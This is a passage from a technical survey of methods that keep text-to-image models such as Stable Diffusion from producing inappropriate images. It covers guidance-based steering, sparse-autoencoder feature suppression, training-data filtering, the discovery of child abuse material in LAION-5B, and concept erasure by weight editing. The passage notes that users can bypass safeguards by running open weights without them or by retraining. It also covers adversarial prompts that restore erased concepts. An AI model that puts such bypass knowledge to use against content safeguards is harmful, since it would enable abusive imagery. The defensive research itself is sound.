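$$\gamma=\mu\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The bracket in the second line is the direction towards the unwanted content, and $\mu$ sets how strongly to push against it, separately for every number in the grid. With $D=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)$,

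$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min(1,\;s_S\,|D|) & \text{if } D<\lambda\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s_S$ is the strength of the steering and $\lambda$ is a threshold. (The paper prints a maximum where this formula has a minimum, but its text describes capping large values at 1, which takes a minimum.) A larger $\lambda$ brings more of the grid under the steering.

In the earlier example, the predictions for one number in the grid were 0.20 for the empty text and 0.30 for the prompt. Here the unwanted text is "bicycle", with $s_S=1000$ and $\lambda=0.01$. If the prediction for "bicycle" is 0.32, then $D$ is 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02, which is below the threshold. The product $s_S|D|$ is 20, so $\mu$ is capped at 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12. The result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.05, instead of 0.95 without the restriction. Elsewhere in the grid, the first two predictions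 might be the same but the prediction for "bicycle" might be 0.22. There $D$ is 0.08, so $\mu$ is zero and the result stays 0.95.

Two further controls affect the timing of the steering. A warm-up period leaves the first few steps unsteered, so the composition stays close to what the user would have got without steering. A momentum term accumulates the steering from step to step, so it grows stronger when its direction stays the same.

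Schramowski and colleagues listed 20 terms as the unwanted text, from hate and violence to nudity and theft, based on the content policies of hosted services such as DALL-E. They offered four strength settings because people disagree about what is inappropriate. The weak setting usually removed superficial splashes of blood but not serious injuries, and it could leave nudity unchanged in an oil painting. When a picture would have shown a nude, the medium setting tended to produce something like a bikini, and the stronger ones something closer to a dress.

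### The I2P test

The researchers built I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) to measure the effect, and later papers on restricting image generators have used it widely. It contains 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. The researchers took 26 keywords from seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and collected up to 250 prompts for each keyword from Lexica, a searchable collection of users' prompts and pictures. Lexica's search compares the keyword with the pictures, so the prompts often contain nothing objectionable. A standard scorer for abusive text rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. A filter that looks for bad words would therefore miss most of these prompts.

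The researchers generated ten images for each prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two detectors flagged it: Q16, which covers many kinds of content, or NudeNet, which looks for nudity. They did not use Stable Diffusion's own safety checker for this, and in the supplement to the conference version Schramowski (2023) gives its high rate of false alarms as the reason. These were the results for version 1.4:

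| Steering | Unsteered steps at the start | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39% |
| Negative prompt | – | 18% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 15 | 29% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 10 | 19% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 7 | 13% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 0 | 9% |

Safe Latent Diffusion reduced inappropriate content more than a plain negative prompt only at its two stronger settings. At the medium setting, the two methods did about equally well, although the paper says that negative prompts mitigate worse. Safe Latent Diffusion also gives control over how much of the picture changes, and it leaves the negative prompt free for the user.

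The 9% in the last row is roughly the detectors' own false-alarm rate, so a model that produced no inappropriate images would score about the same as the maximum setting. False alarms also make the figures in the other rows somewhat too high. If the detectors flag 9% of harmless images and catch every inappropriate one, then about 33% of the unsteered images were inappropriate, not 39%.

Steering reduced flagged images less for the worst prompts than on average. In a sample of 25 prompts run through the unsteered model, the worst could be expected to have about 96% of its images flagged. At the maximum setting this figure was still 60%, although the average had fallen by three quarters.

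Schramowski and colleagues also tested for bias by giving version 1.4 an ambiguous prompt that named one of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the pictures contained explicit nudity, but for Japan more than 75% did. The strong setting reduced these figures to about 9% and 12%. Countries whose pictures had the most nudity before steering still tended to have more afterwards, so the steering weakened the association between country and nudity without removing it.

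Steering reduced image quality modestly. FID, where lower is better, rose from 14.4 to 18.8 at the maximum setting, but around 60% of the people who compared steered and unsteered pictures of ordinary subjects rated the steered one as equal or better.

### Steering depends on what the model retains

The safety checker relies on CLIP to recognize sexual content, and would work the same way on a photograph. Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion instead take the direction to avoid from the U-Net's own prediction for the unwanted text.

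If training had never connected "bicycle" with anything in the U-Net, the prediction for "bicycle" would be close to the prediction for the empty text, or would differ from it in a way unrelated to bicycles. Subtracting it would not keep bicycles out of a picture. The word itself does not describe what bicycles look like, so when steering against that single word reliably removes bicycles and leaves the rest of a street scene alone, that is good evidence that the weights hold this information.

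This dependence is also an advantage. Steering compares predictions for the same noisy grid, so it can respond to a bicycle forming there even if the user never asked for one. It can therefore work on I2P, where the wording of a prompt is little guide to what the image will contain.

Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data, because a model trained without them could no longer be steered away from such content. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, tested steering on several text-to-image models and likewise concluded that a model's representations of "the world's ugliness" can help to align it with human preferences. Rando and colleagues instead recommend selecting the training data carefully, which they expect would prevent unsafe uses much more effectively than any filter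 on the output.

Filtering content out of the training data leaves less to steer with, but the model also draws that content less often, so the loss is a weaker reason to keep the data than it first appears. Filtering would cause trouble for steering only if the model could still draw the content but could no longer connect it with text that describes it. Schramowski and colleagues did not run into this problem when they tried their method on version 2.0, whose makers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. Steering and filtering together worked better than either alone. The text encoder had not gone through the same filtering, though, so they did not test a model with no trace of the content.

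The two sides also make different assumptions about how the model will be used. Keeping the images in the training data makes sense if the steering is always on, but anyone who can run the weights without it gets a model that learned from those images and has no restrictions on its output.

### Steering individual features

Guidance acts on the U-Net's output. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, intervene inside the network instead, using a sparse autoencoder, the same tool with which Shi and colleagues brought erased concepts back. For an activation vector $x$, it computes the feature values $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$:

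$$f=\mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)\right),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b$$

$W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and $b$ are learned, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. Cywiński and Deja trained one autoencoder for objects and one for styles. Each takes the output of a single cross-attention block as its input, which represents an image as a 16 by 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position.

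To find the features for an object such as a butterfly, the method takes each feature's share of the total activity on butterfly pictures and subtracts its share on other pictures. A feature with 3% of the activity on butterfly pictures and 0.1% on the others scores 0.029. Most features score close to zero, but an average of about two per object score clearly higher. These are active on the butterfly itself, whatever the style or background.

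During generation, the program passes the activations through the autoencoder. Where a butterfly feature is more active than usual, it multiplies the feature by a negative number, which reverses the feature's contribution instead of just deleting it. The program then rebuilds the activations, adds back what the autoencoder failed to capture, and passes the result to the next block. This happens at every denoising step and slows generation by about 10%.

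They tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects that comes with its own fine-tuned copy of version 1.5. When the target was a style, a classifier failed to recognise it in 97% of the pictures whose prompts named it, and still recognised other styles and the objects in about 98%. The method worked less well when the target was an object, which the classifier failed to recognise in 84% of pictures, and the classifier identified the requested style in only 77%. SalUn, which edits the weights, did clearly better on objects. Object features are evidently less separate from everything else than style features are, at least in the block they chose.

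Cywiński and Deja also attacked the methods with computer-optimised prompts designed to bring the target back. SAeUron lost little of its effect, while methods that edit the weights lost a lot. Cywiński and Deja took this to mean that the other methods mostly mask concepts. But SAeUron also masks them, and more completely, because it leaves all the original weights unchanged. The attack came through the prompt, with the autoencoder in place, and removing the autoencoder brings the butterflies back.

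The method also worked less well on concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data, and training an autoencoder without labels doesn't ensure that each concept gets its own features. To address this, *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds supervision to the autoencoder's training, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training signal that pushes the activation patterns of different concepts apart.

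### Steering that a computer learns

Someone has to choose which words Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from, how strongly it steers, and when. Newer methods learn some of these settings from examples.

Yuan and colleagues' PromptGuard adds a learned ending to every prompt, made of embeddings that match no real words. They find these embeddings with a method similar to textual inversion, but the aim is to keep something out of the picture. They first edit an unsafe image to make a safer version. Then, with all the weights frozen, they adjust the embeddings until the U-Net's noise predictions for the original prompt fit the safer image better and the unsafe one worse. The training set also includes harmless prompts and pictures so that the ending doesn't spoil ordinary requests.

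The method trains one embedding each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content and uses all four together. The combination worked better than most of the embeddings did alone, and adding a fifth for self-harm did not require retraining the others. Across the test prompts, the share of unsafe images fell from 39% to 6%. Because the U-Net does no extra work, an image took 1.39 seconds, against 1.38 for the plain model and about 7 for Safe Latent Diffusion. Safe Latent Diffusion makes one extra prediction per step, which can't account for a fivefold slowdown, so much of the gap probably comes from its software implementation.

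Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, leave the prompt alone and train a small controller to decide how hard to steer as the picture develops. From a half-finished grid one can estimate what the finished picture will look like. A small network scores that estimate for unsafe content, and the controller uses the score, a few statistics of the grid and its memory of earlier steps to choose a strength $a_t$ between 0 and 1. In versions 1.5 and 2.0 it does this every five steps. The program then computes

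$$\tilde\epsilon_t=\epsilon_t^{\mathrm{base}}-\kappa\,a_t\,d_t$$

where $\epsilon_t^{\mathrm{base}}$ is the ordinary guided prediction, $\kappa$ is a fixed scale and $d_t$ is the direction to suppress. To get $d_t$, the program compares how the prompt and a text about unsafe content each shift the prediction away from that for the empty text. Where the two shifts have the same sign, and the unsafe one isn't negligible, $d_t$ takes the smaller of the two. If the prompt shifts a number by 0.10 and the unsafe text by 0.12, $d_t$ is 0.10 there. If they pull in opposite directions, it is zero.

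The controller learned by trial and error on 1,400 prompts from I2P and 1,400 harmless captions. Its reward rose when the unsafe score fell and when the final picture looked good and matched the prompt, and dropped when it intervened more than necessary. Replacing the learned strength with a fixed value of 0.5 gave worse pictures and less safety. Only the strength is learned. The direction $d_t$ still comes from the model's prediction for unsafe content, so this method depends on the retained concept just as Safe Latent Diffusion does.

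On ordinary I2P prompts, the gain over older methods was small, with 21% of images from version 1.5 unsafe, against 23% for the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. Schramowski and colleagues reported 9% for that same setting. Han and Lee used different detectors, a sample of the prompts and a slightly later version of the model, and these differences are a good reason not to compare rates from different papers.

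The controller did much better than Safe Latent Diffusion when someone interfered with the latent grid partway through generation. Depending on the timing, 28% to 48% of its images were unsafe, compared with 51% to 61% for Safe Latent Diffusion. It is hard to see who would need this protection, because interfering with the grid requires control of the program that generates the picture, and someone with that control could run the program without the controller. More usefully, the method also works on version 3.0, where two of the weight-editing methods in the comparison could not run. Version 3.0 has no U-Net, but it still makes one prediction with a text and another without, and steering needs little more than those two predictions.

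### Who runs the program

A company that hosts the model can apply a checker, steering or both to every request, and change them as soon as someone finds a gap. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* describes such filters on prompts and outputs in the company's own applications and developer interfaces.

The person who runs a downloaded copy makes these decisions. The 2022 release announcement said that users could "readily" adjust the classifier's parameters and that the licence made them responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Many people don't want unexpected nudity in their pictures, and a parent or a teacher may want the strictest setting available. The checker and the steering are useful to them, but aren't an obstacle to someone who wants the content.

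Who controls the program matters more here than whether the weights are open. A business that downloads Stable Diffusion and builds a website around it can choose which restrictions to apply, if any, and its visitors cannot turn them off. When Schramowski and colleagues tried Lexica's newly added image generator, it returned images that the safety checker would have withheld, apparently without any restriction.

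A host's control can also work against its users, who may not know what the host suppresses. Schramowski and colleagues pointed out that techniques like theirs could be used for censorship, and urged anyone who uses their method to state what it suppresses. A person with a downloaded copy can at least read the code, although it took a team of researchers to find out what the safety checker's 17 embeddings meant.

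For the models it releases openly, Stability AI relies on a licence and on filtering the training data. Only the data filter affects the weights that people download.

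## Filtering the training data

If a data filter removes every picture of a church before training, the U-Net never learns what a church looks like, so nobody has to block or steer anything later. How well this works depends on how many of the pictures a detector finds and whether the model can assemble a church from the remaining pictures.

### A score and a threshold

The makers of Stable Diffusion versions 1 and 2 took their training images from LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions that LAION, a German non-profit, compiled from a public crawl of the web. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) report that they started with 50 billion image-caption pairs and used CLIP to drop about 90% of them, mostly because the caption did not fit the picture. They then ran a detector for sexual content on the rest and stored its score, between 0 and 1, beside each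 link. The detector flagged 3% of the images, which they left in the list so that each developer could decide what to exclude. They warned against relying on the tags to create a truly safe dataset.

The detector takes an image's CLIP embedding $v$ and computes a score $p(v)$. The developer chooses a threshold $\tau$ and keeps the image if

$$p(v)<\tau$$

A lower threshold therefore makes a stricter filter. Here is how two thresholds would treat four images, with made-up scores from a bicycle detector:

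| Image | Score | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty country road | 0.02 | Kept | Kept |
| Motorbike | 0.40 | Removed | Kept |
| Bicycle half hidden behind a car | 0.85 | Removed | Kept |
| Bicycle in close-up | 0.99 | Removed | Removed |

The strict filter removes the picture of the motorbike, while the loose one keeps a picture of a bicycle. LAION's detector, like the safety checker, uses a single embedding for the whole picture, so it may also miss a small object in a busy scene.

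### Versions 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives a threshold of 0.1 for version 2.0, which it calls "conservative". The company trained this version from scratch on the filtered images. For version 2.1, released a few weeks later, it continued training the same model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card* lists 55,000 further steps at 0.1, then 155,000 at 0.98. (A paragraph lower down still gives only 0.1, apparently left over from the older card.)

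Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says the company changed the filter because the strict setting had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The new setting produced fewer false positives and, according to the company, still removed adult content.

That last claim looks too strong. When LAION (2024) later inspected images to find a threshold that would remove most of the sexual ones, it settled on 0.45. A threshold of 0.98 removes only images the detector scores as almost certainly sexual. The looser phase was short compared with the whole of training, but at the model card's batch size of 2,048, its 155,000 steps amount to about 317 million image views, which gave the model plenty of opportunity to learn something the first filter had kept out.

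Stability AI also reported better anatomy and hands in version 2.1. A strict filter could well damage both, since it is likely to wrongly remove images of swimmers and athletes, who show a lot of skin. But version 2.1 had both a looser filter and 210,000 more training steps than 2.0, and either could have helped. A fair test would have trained a second copy of 2.0 for the same number of extra steps with the filter threshold still at 0.1. Comparing 2.0 with version 1 doesn't isolate the filter's effect either, because version 2 also introduced a new text encoder. The 2.0 model card includes a warning that faces and people may not be generated properly, but the same warning appears word for word in the 2.1 card, so it is weak evidence about the filter's effect.

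Esser and colleagues state that they used detectors to remove explicit images before training Stable Diffusion 3. When Stability AI released the medium-sized version in June 2024, users posted pictures it had generated of people with misplaced or merged limbs, often lying on grass, and many blamed the filter. The pictures alone don't establish the cause. Detectors may well flag images of people lying down more often than images of people standing up, but weaknesses in the captions or the training could produce the same failures. To find out whether the filter was responsible, someone would have to train two models that differ only in the filter.

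### What a filter takes with it

In 2022, while preparing the data for its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, with the same settings. It trained one on all the data and the other on data without images that its detectors had flagged as sexual or violent. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it. It also produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the other copy produced some women.

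The captions in the DALL·E 2 data pointed to a reason. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that its detectors might be biased as well. It corrected the imbalance by giving each remaining image $x$ a weight in training:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

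A separate classifier estimates these probabilities by predicting whether an image came from the original dataset or the filtered one. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats then make up two thirds of the remaining images, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. In OpenAI's data, the correction reduced the changes for "woman" and "man" to about 1%.

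Giving extra weight to the pictures that remain after filtering restores the proportions of the training data, but not the content that the filter removed. If the filter removed every greyhound, counting the other dogs twice wouldn't teach the model what a greyhound looks like. Similarly, extra weight on the remaining pictures of women wouldn't teach it poses that appeared only in the removed pictures.

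OpenAI had deliberately chosen a strict threshold, which removed about 5% of its dataset, most of that harmless. It relaxed the filters for its next model, and the *DALL E 3 System Card* reports that this provided more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. Both companies started with a strict filter and later loosened it, at least partly because of how it affected pictures of people.

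### The arithmetic of misses

Even a good detector leaves many images behind in a large dataset. If $N$ images include a share $q$ that show the concept, and the detector finds a share $d$ of those, the number it misses is

$$N\,q\,(1-d)$$

If 1 million of 100 million training images show churches and a detector catches 95% of them, 50,000 remain in the training data. If the detector also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99 million images, the developer discards 4.95 million images without a church to remove 950,000 with one.

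The detector would have to find 99.98% of the million churches in the data to leave only 200, which is about the lowest number of training images at which Verma and colleagues saw Stable Diffusion imitate an artist or a famous face. The comparison is loose, because churches vary far more than one person's face does. The missed images are also unlikely to be typical, since a detector will more often overlook a steeple on the horizon than a cathedral that fills the frame, and the model learns less from the steeple. It would therefore probably learn less from the 50,000 missed images than from 50,000 churches picked at random, though it is hard to say how much less.

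### Removing one half of a combination

Removing every picture of a concept may still not stop a model from drawing it, because the model can combine things it learned separately, as in the earlier example of combining horses and stripes to draw a zebra. To prevent this, the developer also has to remove the pictures of at least one of the parts.

The effect of filtering depends heavily on which pictures developers remove. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, a version of GLIDE whose developers removed all pictures of people from the training data and then could not get the model to draw people. This prevents every harmful picture of a person, but few users would want such a model.

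Stability AI tried to remove sexual content from the training data while keeping images of people. Thorn and All Tech is Human, two non-profits, recommend that developers keep images of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content, to stop models from producing images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow recommendations of this kind. Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing images of children from the data would work. They chose to remove these rather than sexual content partly because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

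### A test with glasses

The researchers could not legally or ethically test the prohibited content itself, so they used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. They removed pictures of children from the training data but kept pictures of glasses, then tested how hard it was to generate a child wearing glasses.

They defined success through a game, an approach they borrowed from cryptography. A player may first adapt the model, then gives it a prompt and random starting noise, and wins if the picture shows the target. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

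$$1-(1-r)^n$$

The study reports $Q$, the smallest number of attempts that brings this chance to 95%. If one picture in four shows the target, $Q$ is 11. The developer then sets a time $t_{\max}$ for which the defence should hold, such as 20 years, and checks whether

$$t_1+t_2\,Q\ge t_{\max}$$

where $t_1$ is the time it takes to adapt the model and $t_2$ the time to make and judge one picture. This measures how much work it takes to get the picture. The answer holds only for the players someone has tried, however. One who wins quickly proves that the defence is inadequate, but no number of failures proves it secure.

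Creţu and colleagues first compared more than 20 methods for detecting children in pictures, including programs that estimate ages from faces, models that answer questions about a picture, and searches for words in the captions. On about 10,000 hand-labelled pictures of people from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, the best method found 93.9% of the pictures with children but wrongly flagged 35% of the others. On LAION-Face, a larger collection of pictures with human faces, the best method found 92.4% of them but would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to label the whole collection. The researchers instead used the best method from CC3M, which found 87.3% on LAION-Face.

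This filter removed about 27% of each collection. In CC3M, that was nearly four times the share of images that showed children. The researchers estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M, out of 2.3 million images, and about 519,000 in LAION-Face, out of 34 million.

The researchers then trained models of the version 1 design on each collection, with and without the filter. The two models in each pair started from the same weights and received their data in the same order, so the filter was the main difference between them. Work on edited models usually lacks this control, and the researchers could manage it only by using far less data than Stable Diffusion's makers did. As is standard, they trained only the U-Net and used a pretrained text encoder, whose training data had not gone through the filter.

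Filtering weakened the models' concept of a child and shifted it towards adults, but didn't remove it. Human raters were clearly less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child with glasses, but 12 attempts were enough to reach the 95% mark with the CC3M model, and 9 with the LAION-Face model. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) puts the added effort at up to about ten attempts. When the filtered models did produce a child, raters put the age at about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models.

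Creţu and colleagues take the lower number for LAION-Face as confirmation that filtering protects less when the dataset is larger. This is plausible, since a filter with the same miss rate leaves more images in a larger dataset. But LAION-Face also consists entirely of pictures with faces, and the filter caught a smaller share of the children in it. Either difference could explain the lower number.

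The study also looked at what a perfect filter would achieve. Version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion could not have learned Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon released in November 2022, after the model's training had ended. Neither its name nor any of 20 descriptions produced a picture of it. This is the study's best result for filtering, and it also shows a limit to recombination, since the model could draw cats and cartoon characters but could not produce this particular one from a description. A child with glasses is an easier target, because the category is broad and almost any combination of the parts will count. Further training on pictures of Sprigatito taught the model to draw it, and further training on pictures of children undid most of the effect of the imperfect filter.

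The study concludes that filtering images of children out of the training data offers limited protection for models that stay on a company's servers and none for models with open weights. The conclusion about open weights is right for users prepared to retrain the model. Someone who downloads a filtered model and only types prompts still faces whatever difficulty the filter created, which was small in these tests.

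It is also hard to know how far the numbers apply to the real content. Glasses are common in photographs, cover little of a person and hardly change a body, so they may be unusually easy for a model to combine with a child. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the real content is more complex and that a model may perform differently on it. But models trained on billions of images are probably better at combining things than these small ones. The figures of 9 and 12 attempts are therefore not estimates for any released version of Stable Diffusion.

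Removing images of children from the training data affected other concepts too. The LAION-Face model became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures had children in them. The CC3M model did not, and more than half of CC3M's images show no people. Both filtered models drew older-looking women for "mother". A filter with fewer false positives fixed some of these problems but introduced others, such as making the CC3M model draw fewer playgrounds. A standard measure of overall image quality barely changed in most comparisons, so a developer who relied on it would have missed these changes.

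### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Researchers on child abuse had long assumed that image generators produced abuse images only by combining adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children (O'Brien and Hadero, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, 2023). Thiel then found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B itself (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023).

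Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of technology. The group mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed matches where it could. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the researchers did not view the abuse content themselves. They identified more than 3,200 suspected images. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports 1,008 validated images from more than 32 million entries, and says the researchers considered this a significant undercount. One reason, Thiel told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, is that about 30% of the links they checked were already dead.

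The discovery means that recombination was not the only possible source of the ability, but it doesn't show how much the abuse images contributed. Thiel attributed the early models' ability to a combination of those images, other pictures of children and adult sexual content. Deleting only the abuse images would leave the other two in the data. He argued that removing a few thousand links was not enough, and that the makers of such datasets should consider leaving out whole categories, such as explicit material or pictures of children.

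Stability AI responded that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion, and that removing unsafe content before it reaches a model helps prevent the model from generating it. This argument has some support, because most of the identified images scored near the top of LAION's scale, and even the loose filter for version 2.1 would probably have excluded most of them. Thiel said the first versions had been trained on a broad cross-section of the data, including images the detector had marked as unsafe.

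LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. To make it, LAION compared the original with more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations, plus others from Stanford, and removed 2,236 matching links. LAION calls this an upper bound on the known abuse images, since many of the links were probably dead. The stricter of the two new editions also leaves out every image that scores above 0.45, which brings the total removed to 176 million, or 3% of the original.

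LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough to keep abuse images out, and recommended that dataset makers also use lists of fingerprints. A fingerprint identifies an image that an organisation has already recorded, with almost no false alarms, but it can't identify new ones. Filters can catch new images, but they also miss some abuse images and flag some harmless ones.

Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said of the early version of Stable Diffusion that many people have on their own machines.

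### Easy to add, hard to forget

OpenAI said it filtered strictly because it could always teach a model new things later, but making it forget was much harder. This is a strong argument for a company that keeps its weights private. If the filter removes too many harmless pictures of people, the company can add some back, and no one else can add anything without its permission.

Because the weights are open, anyone can train the model further and add what its makers left out. The filter is still harder to get around than the safety checker, because a user has to collect pictures and train the model rather than leave out a few lines of code. It also helps the many people who never wanted the content and won't retrain the model. But it cannot make the content unavailable, and Creţu and colleagues cite studies in which researchers generated sexually explicit pictures even with the version 2 models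 as released.

Nobody should train on abuse images, whatever the effect on the model. Filtering out nudity involves a trade-off, because a stricter threshold probably makes the model worse at drawing people. Neither Stability AI's announcements nor the users' complaints measure how much worse.

Developers also have to choose what to filter before they know what the model will be able to draw. Training version 2.0 took 200,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, according to its model card. If developers later find that the filter missed something, they can train a new model, which would take a similar amount of computing time, or try to change the existing model's weights.

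## Editing the weights to remove a concept

Editing an existing model takes minutes on one graphics card, and unlike a filter or steering, the edit is part of the weights that people download. Whether the edit removes the concept or only suppresses it depends on what the edit changes.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues divide most methods into two families, output-based and attention-based. Output-based methods fine-tune the U-Net until it predicts different noise for the unwanted concept, which requires running it on noisy grids at many noise levels. Attention-based methods change the matrices through which text enters the U-Net. Some need only text embeddings and a single calculation, so they are much faster than output-based methods.

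### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from 2023, is the best-known output-based method. Its developers wanted a model that draws an image $x$ less often the more the image looks like the concept $c$. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* they wrote this as

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\frac{P(x)}{P(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $P(x)$ is how likely the original model is to draw the image, $P(c\mid x)$ is how likely it is that the image shows the concept, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. Bayes' rule gives $P(c\mid x)=P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. After taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to $x$, the constant $P(c)$ drops out, leaving

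$$\nabla\log P_{\text{new}}(x)=\nabla\log P(x)-\eta\left[\nabla\log P(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P(x)\right]$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to such a gradient, with the same factor in each term at a given noise level. Noise predictions can therefore replace the gradients, which gives a training target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

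This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion apply a similar reversal every time the model draws a picture, whereas ESD trains it into the weights. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the loss as an average squared error:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert^2\right]$$

The training needs no photographs. The copy being trained starts drawing "church" and stops partway. A frozen copy of the original model then makes two predictions for the unfinished picture, one for "church" and one for the empty text. The program combines them into the target and adjusts the first copy so that its prediction moves towards it. ESD's developers repeated this 1,000 times, using one unfinished picture each time.

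In the earlier example, the model predicted 0.20 for one number in the grid with the empty text and 0.30 with the prompt, and guidance at 7.5 turned these into 0.95. With $\eta=1$, the target for the prompt is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If the edited model predicts 0.10 for the prompt and still predicts 0.20 for the empty text, ordinary guidance gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, so asking for a church pushes the picture away from one.

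In the derivation, $P_{\text{new}}(x)$ covers everything the model draws, but the training loss only corrects the response to the text $c$. If a user describes a church in other words, no term in the loss requires the prediction to change.

### Which layers to train

ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u trains only the rest of the U-Net. Its developers chose this division after comparing two pictures of cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car only in the first picture, while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to each other, contributed to the car in both.

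ESD-x therefore suits a concept that people usually request by name. When the target was Van Gogh, it removed the style mainly from prompts that named him, while ESD-u also removed parts of the style from pictures in other artists' styles. ESD-u's wider effect helped with nudity, because many I2P prompts lead to nude images without mentioning nudity. On those prompts, version 1.4 produced 796 images in which a detector found exposed body parts, and ESD-u cut that to 134.

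A stronger edit removed slightly more nudity but did much more damage to pictures of ordinary objects. At $\eta=1$, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on those pictures by 7%. At $\eta=10$, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

Removing objects gave less predictable results. ESD's developers made ten models, each edited to remove one kind of object, and had each model generate 500 pictures of every kind. A classifier recognised a church in 74% of the original model's church pictures and in 54% after the edit to remove churches. Crosses and stained glass often disappeared while the building stayed. The edit to remove French horns worked almost perfectly, but it also reduced the share of recognisable pictures of the other nine objects from 76% to 49%.

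They also tested whether ESD-x depends on the exact words. They edited five models to erase the Eiffel Tower, each using a different description, such as "a famous landmark of Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited ones in 38 on average. The developers concluded that ESD responds to the underlying meaning of the words. This is only partly right, because the edit clearly spread beyond the phrase used in training, but the edited models still drew the tower about half as often as the original.

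Critics soon found other problems with ESD. *All but One* (2023) reports that it tends to replace the erased concept with something completely unrelated and to disturb the layout of other pictures. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with version 3, which turns noise into a picture by a different method, called flow matching. The incompatibility turned out to lie in ESD's original formula, and the idea itself can be adapted. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an adapted loss that applies the same reversal to the velocity, which a flow-matching model predicts instead of noise. This loss also penalises attention to the concept's own tokens.

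### Unified Concept Editing

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dispensed with training altogether. Their method (UCE) replaces the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn text embeddings into keys and values for cross-attention. It needs a list $E$ of phrases to erase and a list $P$ of phrases to preserve, and it looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

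$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum is smallest when the matrix gives each erased phrase a new output $v_i^*$, the old output for some replacement. The researchers replaced artists' names with "art" and nudity with the empty text. The second sum is smallest when every preserved phrase keeps its old output. If a phrase has several tokens, the method matches the last ones.

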